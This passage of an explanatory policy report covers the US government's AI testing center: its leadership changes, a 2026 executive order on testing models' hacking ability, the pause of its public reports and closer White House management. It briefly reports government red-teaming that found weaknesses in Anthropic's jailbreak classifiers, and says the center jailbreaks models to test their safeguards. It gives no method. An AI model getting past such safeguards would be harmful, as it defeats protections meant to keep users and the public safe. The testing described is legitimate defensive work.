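The clearest case involves Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, a system that detects and blocks jailbreaks. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes giving both government testers several early versions to attack, including versions that protected Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 before their release. The testers found a range of weaknesses, and Anthropic used the findings to strengthen the system. Opus 4 came out in May 2025, before the institute became CAISI, so the work must have begun under the old name.

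OpenAI has also credited the center with finding security flaws in its ChatGPT agent, which the company then fixed. Both accounts come from companies that benefit from appearing cooperative, but those companies have little reason to invent weaknesses that their own staff missed and outsiders found.

These tests changed the protections around a model, but there is no public evidence that a test by the institute or the center has delayed or canceled a release or led a developer to limit who could use a model. The reports on Sonnet and o1 do not mention any changes the developers made in response. Developers could have made such decisions privately, since a company that postponed a launch after a bad result would have little reason to announce it.

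*Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost* reports that in June 2026 the government allowed only citizens to use two Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, and that Anthropic suspended Fable 5. No public evidence connects the government's decision to a test by the center.

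## Who runs the center, and who sees its findings?

Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, has also been the center's acting head since July 2026, and two White House officials reportedly help manage it. Developers and national-security agencies still appear to receive the center's findings, but the public has seen no new evaluation of a named model since 23 July.

### The heads of the center

| Period | Head | How it ended |
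|---|---|---|
| February 2024–February 2025 | Elizabeth Kelly | Left a few weeks after the change of president |
| February 2025–April 2026 | Acting heads, including Conrad Stosz; dates unconfirmed | — |
| April 2026 | Collin Burns | Removed, reportedly after four days |
| April–July 2026 | Chris Fall | Resigned after three months |
| Since July 2026 | Arvind Raman (acting) | Still acting head in November |

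Insurance Journal (2025) reported that Kelly wrote when she left that she was "confident that AISI's future is bright". The office then went fourteen months without a permanent director. NIST had no permanent head in early 2025 either. Axios (2025) reported that Craig Burkhardt was running the agency under a rule that let him serve for 210 days, until roughly August, and that Trump had not nominated anyone. Andrew Kane, the center's chief of staff, represented it at a briefing for NIST's outside advisers in March 2026.

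The Commerce Department chose Burns in April 2026, during a fight between the administration and his former employer, Anthropic. Anthropic had refused to give the Pentagon unrestricted use of its models, and Pete Hegseth, who runs the Pentagon, had declared the company a "supply chain risk to national security".

Accounts of Burns's departure differ. According to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026), he reportedly lasted four days. PYMNTS's *US AI Safety Chief Chris Fall Resigns After 3 Months* (2026) cited a report in The Hill that the White House pushed him out because of his ties to Anthropic. MeriTalk cited a Washington Post report that officials had asked him to resign. The Commerce Department's account is milder. Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, wrote that Burns was still onboarding when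 the department picked Fall, and that an official thanked him and said it had decided to go in a different direction.

These versions mostly disagree about whether Burns had really started. The department has given no reason for dropping him, so the Anthropic explanation rests on press reports, but it is plausible. The department presumably knew where Burns had worked when it chose him, so the objection probably came from outside the department. The National Security Agency (NSA) was reportedly using Anthropic's new Mythos model at the time, so the government apparently valued the company's technology even while treating a past job there as a disqualification.

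Before becoming the center's director, Fall ran the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term, held senior posts at the Office of Naval Research and worked on defense programs at the White House science office. He then spent nearly four years at MITRE, a nonprofit that does technology research. He was director when the center announced its testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI.

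Fall's resignation became public on 20 July. CyberScoop reported that the Commerce Department confirmed it but did not explain the circumstances. An unnamed Commerce official told Axios that the appointment was always meant to be temporary, but the department's April announcement called Fall "the next Director" and did not mention a short stay. The official also said that Raman had spent several weeks reviewing candidates. Raman took office at NIST only on 30 June, so the search must have begun about as soon as he arrived, which gives the official's account some support.

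The department expected to name a new director "in the coming weeks" but had not done so sixteen weeks later. Raman, a former dean of engineering at Purdue University, also runs all of NIST. Neither Burns nor Fall has a confirmed next job.

David Sacks, Trump's White House adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, stepped down in March, and PYMNTS noted in July that nobody had replaced him. So neither the center nor the White House had an established figure in charge of AI when officials were deciding how to respond to Mythos. This probably made it easier for the Treasury and the National Cyber Director to take the lead.

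### What the order of 2 June gave to other agencies

Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on 2 June 2026, made three other agencies responsible for testing how well advanced models can hack. The order's text, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), never names the center. It mentions the Commerce Department once, as one of several bodies the lead agencies must consult.

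| Task | Who leads | Commerce's part |
|---|---|---|
| Build classified tests of models' hacking ability | Treasury, NSA and the cybersecurity agency (CISA) | Consulted, through NIST's director |
| Decide which models count as "covered frontier models" | NSA's director | None |
| Design a voluntary system for early access to those models | Treasury, NSA and CISA | Consulted, through NIST's director |
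| Set up a clearinghouse for software flaws | Treasury, consulting NSA, CISA and the National Cyber Director | None |

A developer can ask the government whether a model it is building is a covered frontier model, a category that depends on the model's hacking ability. The NSA director decides after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the CISA director and, where appropriate, others at the Pentagon. The developer can then give the government access to the model for up to 30 days before it plans to release it to "other trusted partners". The developer and the government choose those partners together, partly to help protect critical infrastructure.

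This wording settles when the 30 days end, which press accounts had reported differently. The government gets the model before the trusted partners do, and therefore well before the public. The order also states that it does not authorize mandatory licensing or approval of new models.

Even the consultation was a late addition. The draft that Trump rejected in May left the commerce secretary out of the chain, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the Washington lobbying firm BGR.

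The order is awkward for the center, which already chairs the TRAINS taskforce. Trump gave NSA and CISA, both members of the taskforce, a job in the taskforce's own field without naming the center. In March, NIST had described the center as the "central hub for model testing and evaluation" across government. Since June that description has been hard to apply to hacking, the subject that most worried the White House.

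There is a reasonable case for the change. NSA has hackers and secret intelligence that a small office in a standards agency cannot match. Tests built on that intelligence have to be classified, while Lutnick's 2025 mandate put the center in charge of unclassified evaluations. Banks and power companies that need protection from AI-assisted attacks also deal more with the Treasury or CISA than with NIST.

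The center kept its work on chemical and biological testing, agent security and the assessment of Chinese models, because the order's testing provisions cover only hacking. Its agreements with developers remained in force, and the order does not stop it from running its own hacking tests. The order also directs the lead agencies to coordinate with others "as appropriate", which would allow them to use the center's staff.

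The Congressional Research Service pointed out that the order relies on existing funds and does not make clear which organizations will do technical work such as building the tests. In October, Reuters reported that the center had a role in the government's framework for testing models before deployment, but did not say what it was.

Trump expanded NSA's role again three days after the order, in a national-security memorandum on AI. He directed the Pentagon, the Energy Department, the director of national intelligence and NSA to work with industry on the security of data centers and advanced AI. The Congressional Research Service says this could include joint testing. Developers may therefore have to deal with two government testers, CAISI and NSA, which has far more money and staff than CAISI.

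### Gold Eagle and the Anthropic dispute

In the summer the White House announced Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse for finding and fixing software vulnerabilities. It appears to be the one the order called for. PYMNTS, citing CNBC, reported that the White House did not name the center among the agencies involved.

The omission follows from the order, which had already given Commerce no part in the clearinghouse. Repairing software is also not the center's job. But the clearinghouse will learn which flaws AI systems find in real software, and the center could use that information to check whether its tests predict what models do outside the laboratory.

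Commerce had more influence in June's dispute over Anthropic's models, when the government was worried about jailbreaking. Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026) reports that Lutnick was at the center of the dispute and that his department's teams led the technical discussions. The National Cyber Director, the White House science office, the Treasury's chief information officer and the NSA also took part. One unnamed source said the government had brought in far more agencies than one would expect for a single technical problem.

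The center is the part of the Commerce Department that tests safeguards by trying to break them, so its staff probably contributed. If so, the government still turned to them when it needed technical answers quickly, even though the order signed that month had given others the lead on hacking.

### The halt to publication

On 9 June, a week after Trump signed the order, the Wall Street Journal reported, citing unnamed sources, that administration officials had told the center to pause its public reports on AI models while agencies carried out the order. Gizmodo's summary of the story, *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, named National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross as one of the officials who gave the instruction. The center was to keep testing models and working with other agencies.

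The Journal's sources linked the pause to fears that models such as Mythos could help people carry out cyberattacks or develop biological weapons. They also described a disagreement inside the administration, where some officials thought the order gave a new group work the center was already doing. White House spokeswoman Liz Huston replied that many agencies were contributing to Trump's AI agenda, without confirming or denying the instruction.

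On 26 June, Senator Ted Budd wrote to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, asking them to let the center publish its research "to the extent possible". Lutnick, whose department houses the center, received only a copy. Budd supported NSA's involvement and wanted it to work with the center. Four days after the letter, his office issued a press release with a blunter title, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (Office of Senator Ted Budd, 2026).

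Budd's letter also says that the order lets NSA's director decide when to share test results with developers and researchers. But under the order's text, the three lead agencies decide that together, and the only decision reserved for NSA's director is which models are covered. Either way, the center has no say over the release of results from the classified tests.

The center still published its evaluations of GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 in July, so either the pause had exceptions or officials relaxed it for a time. Officials may have found these reports easier to approve because both models are Chinese, and the AI Action Plan tells the center to publish research on Chinese models' censorship "as appropriate". The UK institute also took part in the Kimi K3 test and regularly publishes its own results, so holding back the American report might have achieved little.

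No evaluation of a named model is known to have followed. The pause was reportedly due to the work of carrying out the order, and the deadline for the tests and the access system was 1 August. The White House had its framework ready by 4 August. If the pause was meant to last only until then, the center should have been publishing more by the autumn.

Members of Congress began asking in August why the reports had stopped, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026), an Associated Press story of 8 November. No public answer to them or to Budd is known. The White House did not answer the Associated Press's specific questions about the center, but sent a general statement about Trump's new Super Intelligence Force and a report on AI risks that he had commissioned from his science advisers.

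The center has stopped publishing results for particular models, but it published new guidance in October and November. The story's claim that it "has stopped publishing its research" is therefore too broad.

Keeping some results secret is defensible, because a criminal could use a ranking of freely available models by hacking ability to choose which one to download. But people who have to defend their networks can also take warning from that ranking, and criminals can compare the models themselves. The center could also publish the scores and withhold the details of the test, as it did with its private benchmarks.

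### Who still sees the findings

| Audience | What it gets | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| The model's developer | Confidential results it can use to improve safeguards | NIST, March 2026 |
| National-security agencies | Findings for use in their own work | NIST, March 2026 |
| The White House | Reports from the center's officials | Unnamed sources, October and November 2026 |
| The UK institute | Results of joint tests | Kimi K3 assessment, July 2026 |
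| Congress | Public reports; any private briefings are unconfirmed | Questions from members, August 2026 |
| The public | Guidance, but no known results for named models since 23 July | The center's publications |

The center designed most of its testing for developers and agencies. According to NIST's March briefing, developers waive their terms of service so that the center can jailbreak their models and look for security flaws, and the two sides share the results in confidence. In May, NIST added that evaluators from across government regularly give feedback through TRAINS. A pause on public reports would not necessarily affect the testing, the confidential sharing or the feedback.

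The public was never guaranteed access to the results. The Congressional Research Service notes that the 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic did not provide for public transparency about testing. The pause took away a fairly narrow set of reports on Chinese models, but those reports were outsiders' main way to judge the quality of the center's work.

The Associated Press contrasted this with car safety. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration crash-tests cars, publishes the data so buyers can compare them, and sets national standards. A business choosing between two AI models can no longer expect a similar government report, even if the center has tested both.

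### The move toward the White House

The first known step toward White House management came in about April 2026. Reuters, relaying a report by The Information on 12 October, wrote that six months earlier Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Cairncross to manage the center jointly with him. The source was an unnamed senior Commerce official. If the report is right, the arrangement began around the time the administration removed Burns and appointed Fall, and it was already in place when Cairncross reportedly helped stop publication.

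The same report, citing an unnamed White House official, said the administration planned to move three senior officials from the center to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. The official attributed the planned move to coordination problems with the Commerce Department. Reuters could not immediately reach the White House or the department for comment.

Each official gave an account that favored their own side. The Commerce official said Lutnick chose to share control, while the White House official described Lutnick's department as the problem. The most reliable point in the story is that Kratsios and Cairncross have a role in running the center, because both officials agree on it.

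In a November Associated Press story, two former government officials said that the administration had recently asked officials at the center to report informally to a White House office, which the story does not identify. They spoke anonymously to protect current staff from repercussions. Their account broadly supports The Information's, but it does not confirm that three people have moved.

The center's formal status has changed little. It is still part of NIST, and NIST's director is its acting head. As of early December, the administration had not, as far as is known, announced a permanent director or a new place for the center in government. Because the arrangement is informal, outsiders cannot tell who approved a particular test or kept a particular report private.

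Kratsios and Cairncross, the center's two reported White House managers, may no longer be the most important officials on AI. In October Trump made Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, his coordinator for AI. Stan (2026), in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*, lists Clayton, Ferguson, Michael and Kupor as its leaders and notes that the group has no statutory authority. Kratsios, Cairncross and Lutnick are not among the four.

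### Independence or influence?

Critics cited by the Associated Press fear that the White House could politicize decisions about dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and that the center's findings could be altered or muted to please the technology industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists said the hope was for "nonpartisan or bipartisan technocratic experts" to make policy in the public's interest. Others argue that being closer to Trump could give the center more prominence and perhaps more money.

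The Brennan Center's *Trump’s Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) had made a wider criticism in June, arguing that the administration's cuts to agencies, contradictory impulses on regulation and openness to outside interests undermined trust in its ability to oversee AI. The criticism of cuts applies less to CAISI than to many agencies, since most of its staff kept their jobs through the dismissals of 2025. The criticism of contradictory impulses fits CAISI closely, because within five weeks in the spring of 2026 the administration expanded CAISI's testing agreements, gave the lead on hacking tests to others and reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing.

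So far, the evidence is strongest for muting, because publication stopped and the reported instruction came from officials outside NIST. There is no public evidence that anyone has altered a finding. In July, after the reported instruction, the center still published an estimate that a Chinese model was only about six months behind the American frontier, which was unflattering to an administration that had boasted of American dominance.

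Burns's removal is the best evidence of politicization. If the press reports are right, the White House rejected a technically qualified director because he had worked for Anthropic, a company it was in conflict with at the time. He would have overseen tests of Anthropic's models, which raised a legitimate concern about conflicts of interest. But the usual remedy is to keep an official out of matters involving a former employer, and the department did not publicly cite a conflict of interest as its reason.

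The claim that the center is being silenced for the industry's benefit is weaker. OpenAI had called for a stronger center just before the reported pause. The reports that stopped had mainly exposed weaknesses in Chinese models, so American companies had little to gain from stopping them. The government also acted forcefully against Anthropic in June, which is hard to explain as deference to AI companies. Still, outsiders would not know if the center had found something embarrassing to an American developer and the White House had kept it quiet.

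The case for close ties between the center and the White House is reasonable in principle. A warning about a dangerous model is useless if it doesn't reach anyone who can act on it, and the White House can assemble agencies and pressure a company far faster than NIST can. Obernolte's bill would give the center's director a place in White House discussions for much the same reason, but it would do so by law and keep the center inside NIST.

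The center's influence has not clearly grown. Kratsios and Cairncross had reportedly been helping to manage it for about two months when Trump signed an order that did not mention it. It then had no named role in Gold Eagle, and the dated commitments under the September accord assigned it no tasks. Commerce's leading part in the Anthropic talks suggests more influence, but that influence came through Lutnick's department. The planned transfer of three officials might increase the center's influence by putting them closer to the people making decisions. It would also remove about a tenth of the center's staff of perhaps 30, including some of its most senior people. The center had already lost Paul Christiano in August.

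This closeness has not yet brought the center more money. The administration has requested a larger budget, but it probably did so before Lutnick's invitation, so the new managers were probably not the reason. Congress decides the amount, and some of its members are still waiting to hear why the reports stopped.
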